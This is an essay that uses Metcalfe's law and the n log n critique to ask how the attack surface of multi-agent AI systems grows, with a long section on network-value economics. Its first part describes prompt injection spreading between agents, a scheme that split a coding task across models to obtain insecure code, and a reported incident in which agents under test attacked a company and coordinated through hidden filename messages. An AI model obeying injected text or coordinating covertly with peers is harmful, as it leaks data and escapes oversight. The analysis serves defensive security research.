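# Metcalfe's law, the n log n estimate and the attack surface of networks of AI agents

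## The quadratic argument and the terms it uses

Metcalfe's law is a rule of thumb that the value of a communication network grows as the square of the number of its users. The square comes from counting pairs. People buy a telephone to call other people who have one, and n telephone users form about n²/2 pairs who could call each other. *Emergence of Metcalfe's Law* (2023) lists several rival laws relating value to size. One comes from Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly, who argued that connections differ so much in value that n log n, which grows far more slowly, is a better estimate.

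The same count can support an argument about danger. AI agents are programs built on language models that act through tools and can read and send messages, and they have begun to work in groups. An attacker who gains control of one agent can try to use it against the others, and an agent whose goals have gone wrong may also influence its neighbours. If every pair of agents is a route for such influence, ten times as many agents means about a hundred times as many routes. The number of routes might instead grow more slowly, as Odlyzko and Tilly thought value does. *ANet Patu-1* (2026), a paper on the value of connection in agent networks, already cites both Robert Metcalfe and the critique that Odlyzko and Tilly wrote with Bob Briscoe.

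### Agents and the text they pass on

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, divides each pass through the loop into planning a step, acting through a tool and observing the outcome. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as running a search, and turns the results into input for the model. A multi-agent system is one in which several agents can affect what the others do or know.

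A small firm might run four agents. An orchestrator receives requests from staff and assigns the work. A research agent searches the web, a coding agent writes and runs scripts, and a mail agent reads and sends email. Suppose someone asks for a price comparison of three suppliers to be sent to the finance team. The orchestrator gets the prices from the research agent, has the coding agent put them in a table, and gives the table to the mail agent with a covering note. The agents exchange only text, and each one's next action depends on the text it has just received.

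Suppose one supplier's web page contains a line, invisible to human visitors, saying that any report on this supplier must go out with the firm's latest contract attached and a copy to a certain address. The research agent includes the line in its summary as if it were a requirement. The orchestrator forwards the summary to the mail agent, the only one of the four that can send anything, and the mail agent attaches the contract.

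This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. It works because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, and the model has no dependable way to tell them apart. *Securing the Swarm* (Gentyala, 2026) describes a procurement agent that reads a supplier's invoice containing an order to transfer the company's reserves. Security writers call an injection indirect when it arrives in a document or web page, as in this case, and direct when the attacker types it to the model. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) uses a separate term, prompt infection, for malicious instructions that arise within the system, for instance through another agent. In the firm described above, the malicious instruction reached the research agent by indirect injection from the web page, then reached the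 other agents by prompt infection through the research agent's summary.

The second stage can be harder to stop than the first, because by then the instruction comes from another agent in the system. The security company Trail of Bits, in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), calls agents in this position "confused deputies", an old term for programs that use their legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The company found that such hijacking can work even when individual agents explicitly recognise the prompt as unsafe.

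Few firms run anything like this four-agent office yet. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding tools, where a lead agent starts worker agents for sub-tasks. They also found agents interacting unintentionally through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

### Why security researchers treat groups separately

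The Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research body, wrote, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". If this is right, testing each agent separately is not enough, and there is reason to consider pairs of agents as well.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal version by constructing two agents, each safe on every input when it runs alone, that form an unsafe system when they can send each other numbers. Its stronger result is that no list of approved agents can satisfy the rule that a two-agent system is safe exactly when both members are on the list. Any list will either admit two agents that are unsafe together or reject a pair that would have been safe. This gives some support to counting pairs, since it means that facts about pairs do not reduce to facts about single agents. However, the paper shows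 only that such pairs exist, not how often agents in actual use combine badly.

Some evidence on that comes from an experiment by Jones and colleagues, described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They tried to get models to write code with security holes. Models working alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but a capable model with strict safeguards (Claude 3 Opus) and a weaker one stripped of them (Llama 2 70B) together succeeded 43% of the time. The attacker gave the hard but innocent-looking parts to the first and the objectionable parts to the second. Because the attacker combined the models' work and neither model had to corrupt the other, the experiment is better evidence that models that are safe alone can be unsafe together than that influence spreads between models.

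There is now a reported incident of agents influencing one another. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the same foundation, Anderson describes how OpenAI agents undergoing a security test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left one another messages in filenames inside a package manager they had compromised, picked up exploits that others had posted, and in some cases gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to carry on. Anderson cautions that many details are still unclear, and that the agents that found this message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

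Hammond and colleagues list multi-agent security as one of seven risk factors in their taxonomy. They treat it as a field because many agents together make new methods of attack possible, and because the connections between agents offer new surfaces to attack. On its *Multi-Agent Security* page, the Cooperative AI Foundation invites proposals on vulnerabilities in multi-agent systems that single agents don't have.

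Only some failures in a group belong under that heading. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works, proposes testing for them by removing the interaction and seeing whether the failure remains. If it remains, the group inherited the weakness from its members, but if it shrinks or disappears, the interaction was at least partly responsible. The review also notes that interaction sometimes makes a system safer. The test matters for growth rates because inherited weaknesses multiply with the number of agents, and only weaknesses that depend on interaction could multiply with the number of pairs. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) reports a roughly similar comparison between single-agent and multi-agent web systems with the same task, tools and browser. One of its attacks, the Telephone Loop, uses delegation between agents to trap them in circular tasks, so it cannot affect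 an agent that has no others to delegate to.

### Pairs, links and density

In network theory, each agent is a node and each connection between two agents is a link. Reid and colleagues use "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message, a structured call from one program to another, or a file that both can read and write.

A possible pair is any two agents in the population, whether or not they can communicate. Each of n agents can pair with n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. (If A influencing B is counted separately from B influencing A, the figure is n(n − 1).) The table compares n(n − 1)/2 with the number of links in two simple networks. In a star, one central agent has a link to each of the others, as the orchestrator does in the small firm. In the other network, shown in the last column, every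 agent has exactly four links, whatever the population size.

| Agents | Possible pairs | Links in a star | Links at four per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 20 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 | 2,000 |

Going from 100 agents to 200 raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 19,900, which is 4.02 times as many. In general, doubling n multiplies the number of pairs by 4 + 2/(n − 1). This factor approaches four as n grows, because the number of pairs grows quadratically, or as n². The ½ in the formula halves the count at every n, so it doesn't affect the growth rate. A quantity that grows linearly doubles when n doubles, and n log n slightly more than doubles, rising by a factor of about 2.2 from 1,000 agents to 2,000.

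Two more terms say how full a network is. The degree of an agent is the number of links it has. In the firm the orchestrator has degree 3 and the other agents degree 1, for a mean of 1.5. Density is the share of possible pairs that have a link, here three out of six, or one half. If k is the mean degree, then

number of links = nk/2, and density = k/(n − 1).

Much of the dispute is about whether density or mean degree stays constant as the number of agents grows. If density stays constant, the number of links grows quadratically, which requires every agent to keep acquiring links. At a density of one half, an agent among 1,000 has about 500 links on average. If the mean degree stays constant, the number of links grows linearly and density falls. With four links per agent, density is 44% among ten agents and 0.4% among a thousand.

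Hammond and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to be larger and faster than earlier networks, and possibly much denser, because general-purpose agents can deal with almost anything. That would favour the quadratic estimate. They made this forecast in 2025, when few multi-agent systems were in use to measure.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms the argument is short.

1. A population of n agents contains about n²/2 pairs.
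2. Each pair is a pathway through which one agent can influence the other.
3. Each pathway adds a similar amount of risk.
4. So the attack surface, the set of entry points and channels through which an attacker can act on the system, grows as n².

No authoritative work on AI security seems to state the quadratic argument outright. The closest statements mostly count components or models instead of connections between agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance write in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that "every individual component" of an agentic system widens the attack surface. If each agent adds a fixed number of components, that growth is linear in the number of agents. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025) likewise counts each model as a potential entry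 point, though it adds that one compromised model can set off failures across the whole network. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, expects interaction between agents to make the attack surface "vast" but gives no growth rate.

The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses the word "combinatorial" to describe the sequences of tool calls that a tester would have to check. An agent with ten tools can make 100,000 different sequences of five calls without interacting with another agent. The quadratic claim is therefore best read as an inference that people draw from the number of pairs, using Metcalfe's law as the model, and it should be judged by its premises.

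The first premise is arithmetic. The second and third are where people can reasonably disagree.

One can use the firm again to argue against the second. The research agent and the mail agent are only a possible pair, with no link between them, yet the hidden instruction got from one to the other through the orchestrator. Someone defending the quadratic argument could therefore count pairs between which content can travel, directly or through others, instead of counting links. In the firm, that is every pair. But all of those routes begin at, end at or pass through the orchestrator, so a working filter there would cover them all, and it is odd to call a system quadratically exposed when one checkpoint can guard it.

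The third premise requires pathways to carry similar risk, and in the firm they plainly do not. A route that ends at the mail agent can leak a contract, while one that ends at the research agent may only waste a search. Yang and colleagues note more generally that the damage depends on what authority an attacker can reach, as well as on which agents. *MESA* (2026), a paper on how to identify the security-critical channels in a multi-agent system, also assumes that some channels matter more than others. But agents can be more alike than telephone subscribers are. A thousand agents may be copies of one design, and Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw can then repeat identically across the population. The premise is much easier to believe for copies that have the same permissions.

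Even similar risks need not add up in the way step 4 requires. Suppose every pair of agents is a pathway, and each pathway independently has a 0.1% chance of being exploitable. Ten agents then have 0.045 exploitable pathways on average and a hundred have 4.95, which is quadratic growth. But the chance that at least one pathway is exploitable rises from 4.4% to 99.3%, so for an attacker who needs only one way in, going from a hundred agents to a thousand changes almost nothing. Copies of one design also break the assumption of independence, because they may share a flaw, and most of the pathways may then be exploitable together or not at all.

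## Metcalfe's law and the n log n estimate

Metcalfe's law assumes that every connection is equally valuable, and treating every pathway between agents as equally risky repeats that assumption. Robert Metcalfe invented Ethernet, the standard way to wire together the computers in an office, and first used the law's n² estimate in a sales pitch for fairly small networks.

### A slide about critical mass

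Metcalfe (2006), in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, recalls showing early Ethernet customers a slide in about 1980 to persuade them to try larger networks. Ethernet then let people share printers and disks and exchange email, but three people in one room could do most of that without a network.

The slide compared two curves. Cost rises in proportion to the number of users, since each new user needs a connection, while value rises as the square. At small sizes the cost is higher, but a square always overtakes a straight line in the end, and Metcalfe called the crossing point the critical mass. If C is the cost of connecting one user and A is the value of one connection, the two are equal when

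C × N = A × N², which gives N = C/A.

Metcalfe's company, 3Com, sold its first Ethernet card in 1980 for $5,000. If each connection were worth $50, a network would need 100 users to pay for itself. By 1982 the card cost $1,000, so at the same value per connection, 20 users would have been enough. The $50 is made up, because Metcalfe never put a figure on A, the value per connection. He said the law "has never been evaluated numerically, certainly not by me".

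The technology writer George Gilder named the law in *Forbes ASAP* on 13 September 1993, according to *Moore's Law, Metcalfe's Law, and the Theory of Optimal Interoperability* (Yoo, 2015). By then people were applying the idea to much larger networks. In 1996 Reed Hundt, who chaired the US communications regulator, said that Metcalfe's law and Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) "give us the best foundation for understanding the Internet". In its announcement of *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong*, *IEEE Spectrum* blames the law for "the mad rush for growth and the neglect of profitability" of the dot-com years.

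In a 1995 column that Yoo quotes, Metcalfe had already conceded that the law might overestimate the value of very large networks, because someone who can reach 50 million people may not have much to discuss with each of them. In 2006 he still defended the n² estimate, but described it as a "vision thing" that applies mostly to smaller networks approaching critical mass. Anyone who uses the law to estimate the exposure of a million AI agents is therefore applying it at a scale where Metcalfe considered it less reliable.

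### Audiences, pairs and groups

Metcalfe's law is related to two others, one in which a network's value grows more slowly and one in which it grows faster. The slower one, Sarnoff's law, is named after the American broadcasting executive David Sarnoff and concerns networks in which one transmitter serves many receivers. Viewers of a television channel don't talk to one another through it, so the value of the network grows in proportion to n, the size of the audience.

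Reed's law concerns networks whose members can form groups, such as mailing lists and chat rooms. Reed (1999) pointed out in *That Sneaky Exponential* that the possible groups in such a network far outnumber the pairs. Each of N members can be in or out of a group, which gives 2^N combinations. Excluding the empty group and the N single-member groups leaves 2^N − N − 1. Ten people can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups, while twenty can form 190 pairs and more than a million groups.

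This is exponential growth, and people often call Metcalfe's law exponential too. The investor who published Metcalfe's 2006 essay introduced the law that way, and a reader pointed out the mistake. Metcalfe's law is quadratic, so doubling the membership quadruples the value, whereas exponential growth would square it.

Reed also recorded a sceptic's objection that most people use the telephone for a weather service, the emergency number and a fixed circle of friends and family, none of which becomes more valuable when strangers join. Reed accepted that this part of the value grows linearly with the number of customers, N, but replied that the part that grows as N² must eventually exceed it. The total value is aN + bN², where a is what the fixed services are worth to each customer and b is what one potential connection is worth. Even if a is a thousand times b, the squared term is larger once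 N passes a thousand.

The reply works only if b stays the same as the network grows. Reed acknowledged that he was simplifying when he assumed that the value of any one possible transaction does not depend strongly on how many people have joined. The sceptic could answer that the average value of a connection falls as strangers join, because being able to telephone the thousandth stranger is worth less to a customer than being able to telephone a sister.

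Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly attacked Reed's law more directly, in a passage that the P2P Foundation's *Reed's Law* reproduces. If each new member doubled the value of a network, ten new members would multiply it by about a thousand, and nobody thinks a network of 50,010 people is worth a thousand times one of 50,000. They accepted that group formation has some value. The same test is a weak objection to Metcalfe's law, under which the ten newcomers would add only about 0.04% to the network's value, so an argument against the square has to address what individual connections are worth.

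### Why n log n

In March 2005, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, and Benjamin Tilly circulated *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*. They argued that the value of a general communication network grows like n log n, faster than under Sarnoff's law and much slower than under Metcalfe's. They thought the lower figure helped to explain the failure of the dot-com and telecom booms. In 2006 they restated the case with the network researcher Bob Briscoe in *Metcalfe's Law is Wrong*. The three accept the pair count, but note that it gives the value of the network only if every connection is worth the same, a condition they call "the big 'if'".

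Odlyzko and Tilly explain their doubts about Metcalfe's law by quoting Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* on the rush to build a telegraph from Maine to Texas: "Maine and Texas, it may be, have nothing important to communicate." Thoreau overstated the point, since people in Maine did have business with people in Texas, but they had more with people in Boston.

Others had made similar remarks. The economist Paul Krugman said in 1998 that most people have nothing to say to each other. In 2002 Andrew McAfee and François-Xavier Oliveau observed in *Confronting the Limits of Networks*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, that an average American's telephone service would hardly gain in value if everyone in China and India suddenly owned a telephone.

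Metcalfe's law can hold even if some connections are worth more than others. Suppose some are worth $100 and others nothing, for an average of $5. If the average is still $5 after the network doubles in size, the total value has quadrupled, as the law predicts. The critics' argument works only if the average falls as the network grows, and they also need to say how fast it falls.

The n log n estimate takes its rate from Zipf's law, a pattern that the linguist George Zipf described in word counts. In a long text, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and the k-th about 1/k as often. The law is only approximate, even for word counts. In a sample of slightly over a million words cited by MeatballWiki, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. "Of" is close to the predicted half, but "and" occurs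 about 41% as often as "the", well above the predicted third.

Briscoe and colleagues apply it to an email inbox:

1. Rank your correspondents by how many messages they send you, and let the first be worth 1.
2. By Zipf's law the second is worth 1/2, the third 1/3, and the k-th 1/k.
3. In a network of n members you have n − 1 possible correspondents, so the network is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n−1) to you. This sum is very close to the natural logarithm of n plus a constant, about 0.58.
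4. The other members get similar value, so the total is n times the sum, which grows like n log n.

In a network of 1,000 the sum is 7.48. The ten best correspondents supply 39% of it, and the 500 at the bottom of the list supply 9%. If the network grows to 2,000, the sum rises to 8.18. The thousand newcomers together add 0.69 to each member's total, less than the value of the single best correspondent. Doubling the network again, to 4,000, would add about another 0.69, because the sum grows roughly logarithmically with the size of the network.

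Doubling a network from 1,000 to 2,000 members multiplies its value by about 2.19 under the Zipf sum and by 4 under the square. The difference arises entirely because the average value of a connection falls from 0.0075 to 0.0041 under the Zipf sum. The gap widens as the network grows. For a million members, n² is a trillion, while n log n is about 14 million.

The new curve also changes the critical mass on Metcalfe's slide. If connecting a user costs five times what the best correspondent is worth, the critical mass is 84 members, the size at which the Zipf sum reaches 5. If the cost doubles to ten times that worth, the critical mass rises to 12,368. Under Metcalfe's formula, with every connection worth as much as the best one, it would rise only from 5 to 10. A network that follows n log n can therefore still pay for itself, but a modest rise in cost may put the required size out of reach.

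The derivation has two weaknesses. Counting messages is a crude way to measure value, since one email offering a job can matter more than a year of newsletters. Briscoe and colleagues also state that email lists usually follow Zipf's law, but they give no supporting counts at that point in the argument.

A less obvious assumption is that each rank has a fixed value. The best correspondent is worth 1 whether the network has 1,000 members or 2,000, so newcomers can only add to the bottom of the list. This fits a network that starts among people who know one another and then spreads to strangers, but not a town whose households get telephones in random order. When half the households have telephones, the chance that two particular friends both have one is about a quarter, and when every household has one, both friends certainly do. The value of the town's network therefore quadruples as its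 membership doubles, even if some friendships are worth much more than others.

The same goes for AI agents. If a firm runs twenty agents that all work on the same accounts and connects them a few at a time, each new agent may be very useful to those already connected, and the square is a fair guide to the network's value until all twenty have joined. If the network grows because unrelated firms start running agents, most new agents will have little to do with the existing ones, and something like the Zipf sum is more plausible.

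### Distance

Odlyzko and Tilly also argue that people deal more with those nearby, even when distance doesn't affect the price of a message. Odlyzko notes that the volume of local traffic on the early ARPAnet, the forerunner of the Internet, surprised the people running it, and that official reports left it out because it was embarrassing. Researchers in many fields estimate the effect of distance with gravity models, in which traffic between two towns rises with their populations and falls with some power of the distance between them.

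The link to n log n is easiest to see if the power is two, so that a contact twice as far away is worth a quarter as much. If people are spread evenly over a plain, circles around one of them at 1, 2, 4 and 8 kilometres form rings, each holding four times as many people as the ring inside it. Those people are twice as far away, so every ring is worth the same in total. Doubling the radius adds one more ring and takes in four times as many people, so the value to the person at the centre grows with the logarithm of the number of people. Multiplying by n members gives n log n again.

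The result depends on the power of distance by which a contact's value falls. If value is inversely proportional to distance, each ring is worth twice the one inside it, and the total grows like n^1.5, faster than n log n. If value falls with the cube of distance, each ring is worth half the one inside it, and the total grows only linearly. The n log n estimate also holds only if the network grows outwards. If the plain stays the same size and fills up with subscribers, newcomers are added nearby as well as far away, and the total grows at least quadratically.

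Physical distance matters little for software. The closest equivalent for two AI agents is probably whether they serve the same firm or have accounts on the same systems, and no one has established an inverse-square law for that kind of distance.

### Networks that refuse to connect

Their last argument is about merging two separate networks. Under Metcalfe's law, joining networks of M and N members adds 2MN in value, because (M + N)² = M² + N² + 2MN. For two networks of equal size, this doubles the combined value. Reed took this gain as the economic reason why separate networks, with an "enormous incentive" to interconnect, had grown together into the telephone system and then the Internet.

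Briscoe and colleagues used the same algebra to argue against the law. Each of the M members gains N people to talk to, and each of the N members gains M, so under the law both sides gain MN, however different their sizes. The operators of a giant network and a tiny one should then be equally keen to connect. They argued that in practice, operators of large networks often resist connecting with small ones on equal terms. Odlyzko and Tilly pointed to peering, an arrangement in which Internet companies carry each other's traffic, as a subject of continuing controversy that n log n helps to explain.

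If a network of 10,000 members joins one of 1,000, each side gains 10 million units of value if value grows as the square of membership. Under the Zipf sum, the small network's members gain 2,398 units, a rise of 32%, and the large network's members gain 953, a rise of 1%. The large network gains less than half as much as the small one and could reasonably ask for payment. Two networks of 1,000 members each gain 9% by joining under the Zipf sum, compared with 100% under the square.

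This argument is suggestive but probably the weakest of the three, and it has drawn a published rebuttal. A large company might refuse to connect because customers of an isolated small network may give up and move to the large one, a reason unrelated to n log n. Because refusals reflect how companies bargain over value, they are poor evidence of how much value there is.

### Other rates of decline

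Zipf's law is one of many ways the value of a member's connections could decline from the most valuable to the least. Weinman (2007), in *On Metcalfe's Law*, considered faster declines. If the values of one member's connections add up to a fixed limit, however many connections there are, the value each member gets levels off and the network's total value grows only linearly with the number of members.

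Zipf's law and Weinman's case both belong to a family described by a single number, s, which measures how steeply value falls from a member's best link to its worst. The following calculation is new and extends the Zipf sum. A member's k-th best link is worth k^(−s). At s = 0 all links are equal, at s = 1 the list follows Zipf's law, and with a larger s the first few links matter more. One member's value is the sum of k^(−s) from k = 1 to n − 1, and the network's total value is n times that.

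- For s = 0, the sum is n − 1, and the total grows like n².
- For s between 0 and 1, the sum grows like n^(1−s), and the total like n^(2−s).
- For s = 1, the sum grows like log n, and the total like n log n.
- For s above 1, the sum approaches a finite limit, and the total grows like n.

The table gives the sum for one member in networks of 1,000 and 2,000 members, then the factor by which the network's total value grows.

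| s | Total grows like | One member, n = 1,000 | One member, n = 2,000 | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n² | 999 | 1,999 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | n^1.5 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 2.85 |
| 1 | n log n | 7.48 | 8.18 | 2.19 |
| 2 | n | 1.64 | 1.64 | 2.00 |

The n log n total lies exactly on the border between totals that grow as a power of n above one and totals that grow linearly. A real network is unlikely to have s at exactly 1, but nearby values are hard to tell apart in data. When a network grows from 1,000 to 2,000 members, the total rises by a factor of 2.27 for s = 0.9, 2.19 for s = 1 and 2.12 for s = 1.1. Few measurements of anything as vague as value could separate these. Similarly, Odlyzko (2005) remarked in *Content is not king* that the gap between n and n log n grows slowly enough for people to go on believing that broadcast content matters more than connection.

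For AI agents, one would rank each agent's links by the harm that could pass through them. A thousand copies of one design with the same permissions would have s near 0. In the small firm with an orchestrator and a mail agent, s would be large, because most of the possible harm runs through one or two links and adding more research agents wouldn't change that much. Metcalfe's law and the n log n estimate are then the same formula with different values of s, and which one fits depends on facts about the agents rather than on the number of pairs.

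### Unequal value and unused links

The n log n derivation gives some value to every connection. The sum runs over all n − 1 other members, and in a network of 1,000 the lowest-ranked correspondent is still worth 1/999. If most connections were worth nothing, the sum would stop early and the logarithm would disappear. People sometimes summarise the argument as the observation that most possible connections go unused. That may well be true of any large network, but the derivation doesn't depend on it.

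The number of used links follows a different rule, which needs one more assumption. Suppose that using a link takes some effort, such as reading a message, and that members ignore links worth less than a fixed cut-off. With Zipf values and a cut-off of 0.01, each member uses only its 100 most valuable links. Counting each direction separately, a network of 1,000 members then has 100,000 used links and a network of 2,000 has 200,000. The number of used links doubles while the number of possible links quadruples, so the share in use drops from 10% to 5%.

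Linear growth of this kind eventually appears for every s above 0, because any list that keeps falling towards zero must cross the cut-off at some rank, and that rank doesn't depend on n. Until the network has about a hundred members, though, nobody's list is long enough to reach the cut-off, so everyone uses every link and the number of used links grows as the square of n. With s = 0.5 and the same cut-off, this phase lasts until there are about 10,000 members. Someone who had seen only small networks might therefore conclude that used links grow quadratically.

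The total value that members get from the links they use also becomes linear in n, so the faster growth of n log n comes entirely from links that nobody uses. The first 100 links on a Zipf list are worth 5.19 to each member, whatever the size of the network. That is 69% of the full sum in a network of 1,000 and 36% in a network of a million.

There are good reasons to expect some cut-off in the value people get from a network. Weinman noted that a user who runs out of time or money stops extracting value, which again makes total value grow linearly with the number of users. Reed agreed that the money and attention available from customers grow only in proportion to their number. The P2P Foundation cites other critics of both laws, who point to the limit on how many relationships a human mind can maintain.

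The cut-off may be far lower among AI agents, since an agent can read a message in seconds for very little money, and the cut-off need not stay fixed. If the cost of using a link halved every time the population doubled, each agent on a Zipf list would use twice as many links after each doubling, and the number of used links would grow as the square of the population, as in Metcalfe's law. Metcalfe assumed that the cost of connecting a user halves every two years. If the cost of using a link fell at the same pace, a population that doubled every two years would roughly meet this condition.

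A link can have value even if no one uses it. Reed defined the value of a network by the connections its members could make, and gave the example of a telephone that can call only the emergency number. People buy one hoping never to use it. An unused link can also create a risk of harm, because an attacker decides which links are worth using. Someone who controls one agent may want to use a channel to another agent that the two have never had reason to use.

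## Replies to the critique and tests on real networks

Metcalfe answered his critics in August 2006, a month after their article appeared in *IEEE Spectrum*. He wrote that nobody had fitted either n² or n log n to the sizes and values of real networks, and he challenged Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly to do it for n log n. He would keep to n² until they did. Other researchers have since tried, mostly with figures from social media companies, and n² usually fits better than n log n. However, it is hard to know how much of that result is due to the size of the networks.

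### A value per connection that changes

Metcalfe also conceded that A, the value of one connection in his formula V = A × n², may depend on n, and suggested that it "heads down after some network size". He was thinking of people with too much email and too many search results.

If A can vary with the size of the network, the formula covers almost any rate of growth, including n log n. The total even shrinks if doubling the network cuts A to less than a quarter of its previous value. The two sides then disagree only about how A changes as the network grows, and fitting n² with a fixed A tests whether A is constant.

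Metcalfe also pointed out that people form smaller networks around shared interests, each with its own n and critical mass. He did not draw the consequence that if a network grows by adding groups of the same size, its total value grows linearly, even though the square holds inside every group. For example, ten groups of 100 people have a combined value of 10 × 100², a tenth of the 1,000² that one undivided network would have.

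In *The Opposite of Metcalfe's Law*, Brad Templeton argued that many networks eventually lose value as they grow. His examples are mailing lists and newsgroups, where growth brings more spam and quarrels but also too many good messages, since nobody can read 500 well-reasoned opinions on one topic. Templeton had refereed the *IEEE Spectrum* article, and in *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law* he complained that its final version had not dealt with this objection.

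In Templeton's case of a list where people ask questions, suppose each member has a 1% chance of knowing the answer to a given question. The chance that somebody knows is 63% with 100 members and 99.3% with 500. Another 500 members add less than one percentage point but double the number of questions. Total value is then at best linear, since each newcomer gets about the same help as everyone else, and it may drop if the experts tire of the traffic and leave. Moderators and voting systems can postpone the decline. McAfee and Oliveau likewise warned in MIT Sloan Management Review that larger networks can be harder to search and sometimes have less value.

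In 2006, Templeton also guessed that the chance of a flamewar, a heated online quarrel, might grow as the square of the membership, because that is the number of "possible channels of anger". This is the quadratic argument about risk, applied to people. A probability can follow n² only while it is small, but his guess still suggests that the harm in a network might grow at a different rate from its value.

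### Potential value and the merger argument

Another defence is that Metcalfe's law describes potential value rather than realised value. Stearns, in *One Word*, says the original claim was about "theoretical potential value", but he finds the phrase so hard to reason about that he replaces "value" with "interest", meaning how interesting a network can be. Companies make money from subscriptions, virtual goods or advertising, which all bring in an amount per user, so on this view revenue could grow linearly with the number of users while potential value grows quadratically.

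Treating the law as a claim about potential value protects it from contrary data, but potential value then has to be defined. If it is just the number of possible pairs, the law is arithmetic and can't be used to work out what a network is worth. Any broader definition needs a way to measure potential value.

The critics also made a weak argument, that if n² were right, operators of large networks would be as keen to connect as operators of small ones. A distinction in the economist Leo Van Hove's *A note on “Cooperative interconnection settlement among ISPs through NAP”* (2017) answers it. Under Metcalfe's law, the value of the whole network grows quadratically, but the benefit to one user grows linearly. Customers choose a network by the benefit to themselves. While networks of 10,000 and 1,000 members stay separate, the large one offers a customer about ten times as many contacts. Once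 they connect, both offer the same contacts, and the large operator loses its main advantage in competing for customers. It may therefore refuse to connect even if total value grows exactly as n².

### Fitting the curves

In one of two tests that appeared in 2013, Metcalfe took Facebook's monthly active users as n and its annual revenue as V, from 2004 to 2013. He adjusted the n² curve with a slider in a small computer program until it looked right. A fit by eye gives no measure of error, so it cannot show whether another curve would have fit better.

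The other test used European statistics on internet use. Madureira, den Hartog and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical validation of Metcalfe's law*, identified 13 ways in which people turn information into economic value and used a quadratic relation to measure how well each one does so. Van Hove (2016), in *Testing Metcalfe's law*, re-examined their results and found that n² fitted better than n log n, which he says they had not found. He also warned against mixing figures for individuals with figures for whole networks. Under Metcalfe's law, the benefit to one user grows linearly with the size of the network, so fitting a quadratic to individual data tests the wrong curve. When two analyses of the same results rank the curves differently, the ranking probably depends a good deal on the method.

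Zhang, Liu and Xu (2015), in *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law*, repeated Metcalfe's exercise with a proper comparison of four laws and added Tencent, the Chinese company behind QQ and WeChat. The n² law fitted both Facebook and Tencent best by a wide margin. The companies' costs also grew as n², which conflicts with the straight line for cost on Metcalfe's original slide. If value and cost both grow as n², the curves never cross, and a network that loses money when small will keep losing money as it grows.

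The companies in these data correspond only roughly to networks. Tencent's n is the sum of QQ users and WeChat users, so someone who uses both counts as two people who could talk to each other. Some of Tencent's revenue also has little to do with its social networks. Van Hove (2016), in *Metcalfe's Law and Network Quality*, removed the unrelated revenue, controlled for changes in service quality, and found that the advantage of n² over the other laws became clearer.

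Seven more years of data gave a different result. *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law* (Zhang and Xu, 2023) fits five curves to Facebook's revenue up to 2020 and Tencent's up to 2019. The table gives each curve's typical error as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest annual revenue. The last column excludes Tencent's revenue from e-commerce, financial technology and other business unrelated to its social networks.

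| Curve | Facebook, 2004–2020 | Tencent, 2003–2019 | Tencent, social networks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 14.8% | 16.9% | 11.1% |
| n log n | 14.3% | 16.4% | 10.7% |
| n² | 5.7% | 10.9% | 6.1% |
| n³ | 2.6% | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| n⁴ | 6.8% | 7.7% | 5.1% |

The n log n curve fits badly, about as badly as a straight line. This is expected at Facebook's scale, because the number of users grew from 1.23 billion in 2013 to 2.80 billion in 2020, and the logarithm rises by only 4% over that range. We can use the data to distinguish a curve that bends sharply upwards from one that barely bends, but they provide almost no evidence on whether n log n is better than n.

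For Facebook, n² gave the best fit in every period ending between 2010 and 2013, and n³ in every period ending later. The best-fitting A in the n² formula doubled between the fit ending in 2013 and the one ending in 2020, so the value per connection was not constant. The n³ coefficient was more stable, staying within about 5% of the same level in the fits ending from 2013 to 2020. But counting pairs gives no reason to expect cubic growth. Zhang and Xu suggest that subgroups add value beyond the pairs, as in Reed's law, but they don't test the idea separately.

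Zhang and Xu also tested two smaller companies, Weibo and LinkedIn, using five annual figures at a time. For Weibo, n log n fitted best in the first period and n² in all the later ones. For LinkedIn, n log n fitted best in the periods ending from 2014 to 2017, and n² after that. They take this as a sign that Metcalfe's law applies widely. It looks more like each company moved from one law to the other over time, which should not happen if a single law relates value to size.

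### Why revenue over time misleads

Each of these tests follows one company over time, and more changes than its number of users. Facebook's services improved, phones and connections got faster, and advertisers learned to pay more for each user. Users in some countries also became richer, which made them worth more to advertisers even if they had no more friends online. Metcalfe himself described this problem in 2006, when he wrote that A had been rising since the 1980s because the internet now offered shops, search engines and blogs as well as shared printers.

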